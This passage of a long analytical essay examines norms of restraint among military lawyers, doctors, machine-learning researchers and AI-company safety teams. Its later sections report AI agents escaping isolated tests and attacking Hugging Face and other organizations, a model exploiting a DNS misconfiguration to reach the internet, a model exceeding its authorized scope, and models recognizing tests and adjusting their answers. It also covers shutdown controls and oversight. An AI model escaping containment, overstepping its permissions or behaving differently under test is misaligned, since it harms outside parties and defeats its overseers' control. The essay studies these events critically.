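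The strikes might have gone ahead even without the February dismissals. Officers with long careers did not overrule anyone in 2003 either, and the Office of Legal Counsel would have outranked the dismissed lawyers too. The dismissals may have had more effect on advice that never reached the press. A colonel who has seen two generals lose their posts may phrase a doubt more gently or keep it to himself, and outsiders will find no record of that.

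Public reminders of the norm also became risky. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders, which is what the military teaches them. Hegseth censured one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and moved to reduce his retirement rank. A federal judge blocked the punishment in February 2026.

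### Which protections helped

A separate reporting line helped most in the interrogation dispute. Haynes could stop Dalton's review through the officer she worked for, but Mora reported to someone else and got his own information from Navy investigators. That protection was limited, because the service lawyers and Haynes were all subject to the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of the law and all served a president who could replace them. A separate line therefore gives an objector time and a hearing, but it protects her best against officials in the middle of the hierarchy.

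Professionals who owed a duty to people outside the organization could take their objections outside it too. Military lawyers took their case to the bar association, and one of them, Charles Swift, went to court. Swift was a Navy lawyer whom the military had assigned to defend the Guantánamo prisoner Salim Hamdan, and he helped bring the case that Hamdan won in the Supreme Court in 2006. He owed a professional duty to his client, even against the government that employed him. The Navy passed him over for promotion soon afterwards, and he had to leave. The psychologists had a similar duty to avoid harming people, but their professional association had interpreted that duty to suit an employer.

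Professional bodies' power to discipline has had the least effect, mainly because they seldom used it against people who had done what the government wanted. Investigators at the Justice Department found that the two lawyers mainly responsible for its interrogation opinions had committed professional misconduct, but in 2010 a senior department official reduced the finding to poor judgement and did not refer the lawyers to their state bars. The psychologists' association took almost seven years to close a complaint against a member who had advised on interrogations at Guantánamo, and did not charge him. New York's licensing office had declined to act because it did not regard his work at Guantánamo as the practice of psychology.

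Governments have also taken away medical boards' power to punish doctors who take part in executions. North Carolina's board threatened in 2007 to discipline doctors who did so, and the state's supreme court ruled two years later that it could not. Missouri passed a law that forbids licensing boards to punish members of an execution team. Private bodies can be harder for a state to stop. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it would revoke the certificates of members who took part, and most hospitals want their anaesthetists to hold one. But the 298 anaesthetists in Missouri had turned the state down four years before the board's announcement.

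## Machine-learning research culture: surveys, conference rules and open letters

The anaesthetists who turned Missouri down could lose their licences, and their professional society had told them to stay away. Machine-learning researchers, who build systems that learn from data, need no licence, and no professional body can stop them working. They share a literature and a handful of conferences, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are among the most prestigious. Reviewers at these conferences decide which papers get in, and a few accepted papers can get a student a job. If the occupation has norms of its own, newcomers probably learn them at these conferences and from their supervisors.

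### Publish, share and beat the benchmark

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that mainstream researchers measure progress on benchmarks (shared public tests with published rankings), commonly release code and data, and submit papers to peer review. The field also rewards novelty and rapid publication. A student who finds a better training method will often post the paper online before peer review, because a rival group may post the same idea first.

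The habit of sharing code can spread quickly. In 2019 the organizers of NeurIPS began encouraging, but not requiring, authors to release their code. The organizers reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three-quarters in a year. Some authors may have shared code to please reviewers, but most seem to have needed little persuading.

Openness is weaker inside companies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts, which surveys researchers, believes its samples include too few people from frontier developers because those companies publish less and less at the leading conferences. Researchers who move from a university to such a company evidently learn to keep results to themselves. They can keep the other two norms, since companies also compete on benchmarks and speed.

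The release of GPT-2 in 2019 suggests which norms machine-learning researchers took for granted, because it shows whom they expected to explain themselves.

### The delayed release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. The company said people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. It described this as an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about when researchers should withhold their work. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

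Many researchers objected to the delay. Some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others complained that academics could not check its claims without the model. OpenAI had to justify waiting, as the Challenger engineers did, while few people had asked the makers of earlier text generators why they published them in full.

The delay also failed to keep the model out of circulation, because one developer can do that only while nobody else is both able and willing to reproduce the work. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

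The critics were largely right about GPT-2, which did little visible harm. Supporters of the delay could reply that researchers needed to practise holding back before anyone built a dangerous model. That reply fits the training theory, which emphasizes rehearsal.

Researchers did not adopt staged release as a common rule. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers, and its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data, citing both competition and safety. Meta and others published the weights of models far more capable than GPT-2, and in 2025 OpenAI released the weights of some models too. Developers now withhold a great deal, but mostly where secrecy also protects their business, so their conduct is weak evidence about whether they would withhold a model at a loss.

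### From impact statement to checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to make researchers think about harm by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Researchers whose work was purely theoretical could write that this did not apply. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethical review, and the organizers rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds.

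*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed a sample of the statements. Authors discussed bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but they differed widely in how specific they were and how sure they sounded. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of its purpose.

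Neither study could show whether anyone had dropped or changed a project. Such changes were unlikely because authors wrote the statement after finishing their experiments, close to the deadline, when they had good reason to write something harmless and almost no reason to abandon the paper. A question at the start of a project might have affected what they built.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which it has since extended. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to each item and add a short justification. One item covers whether the paper discusses harmful as well as beneficial effects on society, and another covers safeguards for releasing models or data that people could easily misuse. Most of the others concern ordinary good practice, such as reporting error bars and the computing resources used. By 2024 the organizers were rejecting papers without a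 checklist before review, but an honest "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection.

ICML asked for impact statements again from 2024. Its template included a ready-made statement that the work may have many consequences for society and that none needs highlighting. Authors can paste this in without having thought of any consequences.

Authors now routinely fill in the form because a paper without it may not be reviewed. There is much less evidence that they now ask themselves whether to do the work before they start it. Like the oaths that named an exact act, a requirement to report who tested a model for misuse before release, and what they found, might do more than a general question about society, though authors would still be free to build the model.

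Navaie looked at a pilot sample of ten papers on AI safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems behave acceptably. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. One person coded the sample, and it is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, the pattern fits a field where authors readily add a paragraph about limitations but have little incentive to get an outside check.

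### A proposed code for safety research

Navaie's remedy is a code of eight principles for safety research, with a scoring rubric that conferences, funders and laboratories can apply. One principle requires independent verification. The code also has four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can let others check a claim without publishing dangerous or commercially confidential information.

The argument for separate rules is that safety claims need different evidence from most machine-learning claims. A success rate of 99.9 per cent, excellent in most machine learning, still means 1,000 failures a day if people use a system a million times a day, and a safety claim depends on how bad the worst of those failures could be. Researchers also have to show that a system will not do something even when someone tries to make it do so, which a list of successes can't establish. Navaie compares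 this with aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but does not propose that figure for AI, because nobody has the data to calculate it.

Navaie treats adoption of the code as a coordination problem. A group that waits for outsiders to verify its results will publish later than one that doesn't. Conferences could remove this disadvantage by applying the code to everyone, as they did with the checklist, but they have little power over companies that no longer want to publish there. The code governs only the evidence behind safety claims, so a researcher who follows all eight principles can still train any system she likes.

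### What large surveys show

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10 per cent) replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers.

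Among these researchers, 72 per cent wanted more work on AI safety, compared with 70 per cent in the 2023 survey, according to AI Impacts. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also found a strong majority when they surveyed 524 authors from two top conferences in 2019. However, it was easy for researchers to agree because, unlike the soldiers in Bell's surveys, they did not have to say what they would give up for more safety work.

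AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Slower progress was the choice of 34 per cent, faster progress of 34 per cent and the current pace of 29 per cent. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year. Researchers this evenly divided do not take restraint for granted, and those who want slower global progress may not be willing to slow their own work.

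About half the respondents put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 10 per cent or more, which is higher than these answers might suggest. Critics have long suspected that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections to the choice of venues and to self-selection in the 2023 round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, that respondents were paid, and that those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners inflated the 2023 median, but it doesn't rule out that the nine in ten who ignored the later survey hold different views about slowing down.

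*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger survey, with answers from more than 4,000 researchers. Portfolio reports that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4 per cent. The finding is compatible with the results above, because a person who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance when asked may still worry more about misinformation from day to day. The unprompted answer is arguably more relevant to internalization, since a norm works automatically only if it comes to mind without prompting.

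*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that the least familiar are also the least concerned. Teaching these concepts might make researchers more cautious, but the link does not show that it would, because people who were already worried are also more likely to have read about the subject.

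There is weak evidence that opinion has moved since the end of 2024. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026, in which almost 40 per cent favoured slowing the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping, probably from the same poll. With 103 respondents, the true share behind the 40 per cent figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, even if the sample was random. Cybernews also asked different questions from AI Impacts.

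### Work that researchers would refuse or withhold

The researchers surveyed in 2019 overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but they objected less to work on military logistics. Thousands of Google employees had acted on a related norm in 2018, when they protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. In response to the protests, the company also pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the pledge in 2025.

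Apart from weapons, AI researchers seem reluctant to call anything off limits. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports whether AI researchers and members of the public agreed that developers should never build AI that has experiences of its own. The researchers tended to disagree, averaging −0.70 on a scale where negative numbers mean disagreement, while the public leaned slightly towards agreeing, at 0.20. The researchers were, however, close to neutral on whether developers should actively try to build such systems.

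Machine-learning researchers have been more open to checks on publication. A strong majority of those surveyed in 2019 thought that machine-learning institutions should review work for potential harm before publishing it. NeurIPS introduced its impact statement the next year, but neither the statement nor the checklist is a review that regularly blocks results because they are too dangerous to publish.

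*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a newer study about AI that does AI research, which could speed up every other danger. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier developers and four others used to. The sample was not random, since some participants recommended others, but it includes people whom conference surveys tend to miss.

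Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines" whose crossing would trigger a strong response. Some pointed out that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, gradually stops matching the danger it is meant to mark, while a vague one is impossible to enforce. Almost all the participants preferred measures that would make developers reveal what they were doing.

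Seventeen participants expected developers to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal use, mostly for reasons other than restraint. In twelve interviews, participants mentioned protecting a competitive advantage, and in ten they mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use for its own research instead of selling. Security or keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading came up in only six. A company that withholds a model for either of the first two reasons still uses it internally, and several participants worried that progress would accelerate where outsiders could not see it.

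Field and colleagues found a cultural gap between universities and companies. Participants from frontier developers said that colleagues often discussed runaway self-improvement and that their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture of scepticism in which anyone who raised the subject might look like a crank. Some of this gap is a selection effect, because "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. As a result, the people with the most access to the technology talk most freely about its dangers, and they continue to build it. Regular discussion could prepare them to stop, but it could also make the danger feel familiar, much as reviews at NASA made damaged O-rings seem routine.

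### Two letters in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" at its launch, asking governments to limit the pace of frontier development. On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a letter about containment, which means stopping an AI system from reaching networks and computers it has no permission to use. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and to keep, and eventually publish, a register of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight.

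The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Their recent evidence was that AI models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and broken into outside systems. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said days earlier that existing EU law could deal with such risks.

The signatories mostly wanted governments to impose a limit. A signatory can go back to the same project after signing, just as a driver can campaign for a lower speed limit and keep driving at the old one until it changes. She isn't necessarily a hypocrite, since she may believe that stopping alone would achieve nothing because a competitor would hire her replacement or finish first. But her conduct does not yet show a norm of restraint, because she is still doing the work she wants governments to limit.

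Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to analyse how a party should decide whether to start a process of AI improving itself when another party faces the same choice. An example with invented numbers shows when a norm could be enough without a law. Suppose two developers each get 10 if both wait and 2 if both start. If only one starts, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A developer that thinks its rival will wait with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from waiting and 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from starting. Waiting is better when *p* is more than one half, so a shared norm could work just by making each developer confident enough that the other will wait.

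Suppose that starting alone is worth 12 because the winner takes the whole market. Starting then yields 2 more than waiting whatever the rival does, so confidence that the rival will wait no longer helps. Either somebody has to enforce the limit, or the people involved must have internalized the norm and refuse without calculating the payoffs. Signatories who think they are in this situation have good reason to ask for a law.

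The October letter did include one request that organizations could meet at once. The scientists said that anyone developing or testing AI with cyberattack capabilities should adopt strict containment standards without waiting for governments. This would be a better test of a norm, because outsiders could in principle check which laboratories had complied.

In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, both letters belong to the first stage of a norm, its emergence. Dunant, too, had to ask governments for a treaty before armies taught its rules. Researchers can see from a public list of signatures how many colleagues agree with them, which may help with the next stage. But an employee can't tell from 1,100 signatures how many people at her own company declined to sign, whereas the soldiers in Bell's experiment knew what share of their comrades objected.

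### Obstacles to carrying a norm

Even if most researchers came to favour restraint, their occupation is poorly equipped to pass it on. Medicine can teach every future doctor the same rule because they all go to medical school, whereas machine-learning researchers come from computer science, physics, mathematics and software companies. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 71 per cent of the 4,000 people surveyed had a PhD, so universities train most of those who publish. But a doctorate shows that someone can do research, and a university cannot revoke it if the holder later builds something reckless. Nobody needs a doctorate to train a model, and making one compulsory would require a licensing system.

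Researchers who move easily between employers may bring careful habits from one company to the next, but they may also bring methods that their old employer was withholding. Three of the interviews by Field and colleagues raised doubts that developers could keep a lead secret when staff leave, spies are active and rivals make the same discoveries. Easy movement also weakens refusal, because staff who object can leave and be replaced by people who don't. The company then loses its most cautious staff, who can no longer influence its work.

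Differences between countries add another difficulty. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted useful products. Participants from Germany and Britain described similar scepticism. A few interviews can't represent three countries, but researchers who see no danger in a system have no reason to hold it back. An international conference could set one rule for them all, but it would have to persuade them that the rule was worth following.

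The newest obstacle is that machines do more of the research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AI agents that now run complete projects, from proposing an idea to carrying out the experiments and writing the paper, though it remains unclear how well they can speed up frontier research. An agent does not spend years as a student or worry about its classmates' opinions. A developer might train it to decline certain work, but the developer would control that rule and could change it in the next version.

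Automation would also reduce what people can achieve by refusing to work on a project. If a project needs 100 specialists and only 60 of the 120 qualified people are willing, it can't go ahead. If agents do most of the work and the project needs only ten specialists, the same 60 refusals no longer stop it. One professor told Field and colleagues that companies would need fewer researchers as AI improved itself, and that those left out would "become irrelevant".

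## Safety teams inside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

If refusals by individual researchers come to matter less, restraint will depend more on procedures inside the companies. The leading frontier developers employ safety teams to assess or reduce the dangers of their models. The developers are also bureaucracies, so they could in principle carry a norm of restraint much as a staff office keeps hospitals off a target list, whatever the individual clerk believes. Outsiders can rarely watch safety teams work as Becker watched medical students, so most of the evidence comes from company documents, staff changes and decisions about particular models.

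### Whom safety teams answer to

Some safety staff test whether a model can help a novice make a known pathogen or break into a well-defended network. Others build safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, and other staff monitor models in use and investigate incidents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how safety teams' findings reach the people in charge. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it would create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.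 In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

If a new model reaches High on the cybersecurity tests, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company may not deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If the model reaches Critical, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a stricter standard. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but the framework also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

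Like judge advocates in the armed forces, safety staff advise without making the decisions. Unlike a judge advocate, however, a safety researcher at OpenAI has no licence from an outside body, and her closest equivalent to a separate hierarchy is the board's committee.

Other developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

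Some of these procedures now have a basis in law. OpenAI wrote its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with a California statute and a European Union code of practice. The framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and it must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Several officers can propose changes, but the legal department runs the process. OpenAI must publish material changes within 30 days.

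According to the theory of routine, this is how a norm enters an organization. An employee who joins in 2030 and has never met the people who drafted the framework will still have to write the justification. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a holistic judgement, so staff could complete every form and still approve a reckless release.

### Teams closed, merged and moved

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave them four years and promised a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 both men resigned, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Fortune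 reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. If that is right, honoring the promise never became routine at OpenAI, because the team had to keep asking for resources the company had already pledged.

In September 2024 OpenAI set up a team called Mission Alignment to explain its mission to employees and the public. The team had only six or seven members, but it was the closest thing OpenAI had to an office for teaching newcomers the company's norms. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team and reassigned its members. OpenAI described this as an ordinary reorganization.

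A larger change came in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and that a new vice-president would lead a combined safety and research organization. The news appeared on 11 July, the day OpenAI's agents began attacking another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the reorganization can't have been a response to it.

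In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

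They disagree partly about what to call this arrangement. The more important issue is whether anyone below Jain still considers all the risks together, since Constantin concluded that no single team did. OpenAI had its own reason to care about this. It warned in its 2025 framework that a model good at hacking and able to work alone for long periods might get past isolation and monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and a specialist in autonomous agents might each see only half of that danger.

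According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into global affairs, the department that deals with governments and the public. Critics feared that the team would lose its independence, its access to the laboratory and its ability to detect threats.

Two of Dickinson's conditions for influential military lawyers, closeness to the troops and a separate hierarchy, help compare the two reorganizations. OpenAI's merger keeps safety staff close to the researchers but puts both groups under an executive who must also deliver new models. Google's transfer separates the team from the people who build models, without obviously making it more independent of the company's commercial interests.

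The closure of a safety team is weak evidence that a company has abandoned restraint. The work may continue elsewhere, and a closure is more likely to make the news than a dozen new hires. Departures can still change a company even if nobody who remains changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 safety staff would try to delay a doubtful release. If half of them resign after a reorganization, along with one in ten of the others, the share of staff who would try to delay the release falls from 30 to 19 per cent.

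### Anthropic drops one limit and keeps another

Leike moved in 2024 to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with an emphasis on safety. In September 2023 Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with a version that relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

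Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one sets the pace and the world is no safer. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit compared with keeping it on paper and breaking it later.

But the new condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. It also could not work as a rule for the whole industry, because at most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, even if they all thought the risk too high.

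In the same week Anthropic kept a different limit under heavy pressure. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted permission to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that attack without human involvement. Hegseth, the defense secretary, set a deadline of 27 February, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to give way. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined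 to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use what they buy. This is a fair argument about elected government. Anthropic could answer that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers wrong or unsafe, and that surveillance laws were written before anyone could analyse millions of people's records automatically.

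Anthropic kept its limit on autonomous weapons but dropped its pledge to pause, perhaps partly because of who carried each norm. Machine-learning researchers already strongly opposed autonomous weapons in 2019, and Google's employees had protested over a military contract the year before. Anthropic might have faced a similar protest if it had given up that limit. The pledge to pause had no comparable carrier outside the companies' own policy documents. Anthropic could also survive without a government contract more easily than it could survive falling a generation behind its rivals.

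Even the limit that Anthropic kept does not look like an automatic refusal. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were not reliable enough to control them, so his answer could change for future models. He was weighing the option in public, though he refused it despite serious consequences.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year the companies held back on several occasions, each time after their own models had got out of control.

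From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated test reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hundreds of agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model posed a Critical cybersecurity risk, and it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

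On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and developers reward success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing the new model, GPT-6 Astra, to selected organizations on 3 September.

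Another escape followed on 20 September. According to OpenAI's later account, summarized in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September Reuters relayed news that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

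Anthropic disclosed similar trouble on 30 July, when it said its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise) for several weeks.

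These decisions count as restraint because the companies chose to stop work they could have continued. The pauses were also short. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, although that accident killed the crew and these incidents apparently killed nobody. Eleven days is about 3 per cent of a year, a delay that a developer can accept even in a close race.

The changes that followed may matter more than the pauses. OpenAI says it no longer connects its training environments for frontier models to the live internet, and it has added several layers of isolation. It also built what it calls a Control Room, which can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. Because this control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, research teams do not have to build their own shutdown mechanisms, and it applies to researchers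 whether or not they believe in the danger.

### Automatic, calculated or forced by an incident

The dropped pledge and the shelved model are the clearest cases for the table of predictions, because each involved an explicit choice about whether to hold back. Four of the table's five questions apply to them, but the one about change during training would require surveys of new and experienced staff.

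| Question | Anthropic's dropped pledge | OpenAI's shelved model |
|---|---|---|
| Does restraint persist when sanctions lapse? | It lasted over two years with little outside enforcement, though apparently without ever forcing a pause | Unknown, because investigators were already examining the company |
| Does it survive a change of leader? | The leaders who made the pledge also withdrew it | Unknown, because the leaders have not changed |
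| Does it hold when it is costly? | No. Anthropic gave it up because it could have lost ground to rivals | Yes, for one release, but releasing the model could also have been costly |
| Do members ask for justification only from violators? | No. Anthropic explained the withdrawal, but a future pause would also need a special justification | Probably not. OpenAI had planned the release before its tests gave a reason to stop |

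Anthropic rejected the pledge after comparing the benefit of stopping alone with the competitive position it might lose. Its public explanation shows that it recognized a norm, by the test Finnemore and Sikkink applied to American policy on land mines. But people who have internalized a norm do not drop it because a competitor ignores it.

OpenAI probably held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of the model's own test results and partly out of self-interest. The results were a direct reason to hold it back and might have been enough on their own. But two escapes had happened shortly before, and California had opened a formal investigation that month, so OpenAI had a lot to lose by releasing an agent that exceeds its authority. Nobody can tell from this one decision what OpenAI would have done with the same results and no investigation.

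A better test will come when a model gives ambiguous results long after the last publicized incident. If staff then routinely delay the release and ask anyone who wants to go ahead for evidence, restraint will have become normal practice at OpenAI. The company has at least proposed a rule of this kind. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI calls this standard "aspirational" and was still working on a framework for applying it.

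### The argument that these companies are drifting

The same record can be read less favourably using Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies can follow every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through the procedures. They describe four mechanisms drawn from the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

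Production pressure gradually forces people who want to wait to prove that there is a danger. Barkett and colleagues see the same pressure in competition among a few AI companies and between the United States and China.

Earlier success can also create false assurance. If a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company gains confidence in both the model and the tests, and it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. In December 2026, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI said that passing safety tests does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, partly because models can recognize a test and adjust their answers. It recommended combining fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for misconduct. The warning suggests that some people at OpenAI are resisting false assurance,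 though it doesn't show whether they prevail when a release is due.

Structural secrecy occurs when information fails to reach the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides it. At Three Mile Island, operators had handled small faults informally for years, so nobody with authority saw how far practice had moved from the written procedures. In an AI company, a safety researcher may record a worrying result that never reaches the executive who approves the release.

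The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator, whose managers overruled objections from their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues point out that AI companies likewise write, apply and enforce most of their own safety rules.

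The evidence that this is happening in AI companies is thinner than the account of the mechanisms. Barkett and colleagues cite the public resignations of safety researchers, revisions to safety policies, the gap between test scores and behaviour in use, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. They support the claim that the burden of proof has shifted with general works about AI races, including a book published in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. Such works can explain why the burden might shift, but they aren't evidence that it has done so inside a particular company.

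Barkett and colleagues admit that their contribution is conceptual and that they have no "smoking gun". Resignations and policy revisions could equally come from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which means that all three ended in disaster. Like studies of Challenger alone, their paper does not compare these cases with organizations that had the same features and stayed safe.

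They do propose a useful test. If companies are learning, they should change their policies when new information about safety arrives. If deviance is becoming normal, they should loosen their policies in response to competition. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic loosened its pledge because of competitors, and OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. But both companies tightened their controls after the incidents of 2026, as companies that were learning would, though companies that merely feared prosecution would have done the same.

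The dropped pledge is also a poor example of normalization in Vaughan's sense. NASA gradually came to accept O-ring damage over successive flights, while Anthropic changed its rule in a single public decision and gave its reasons.

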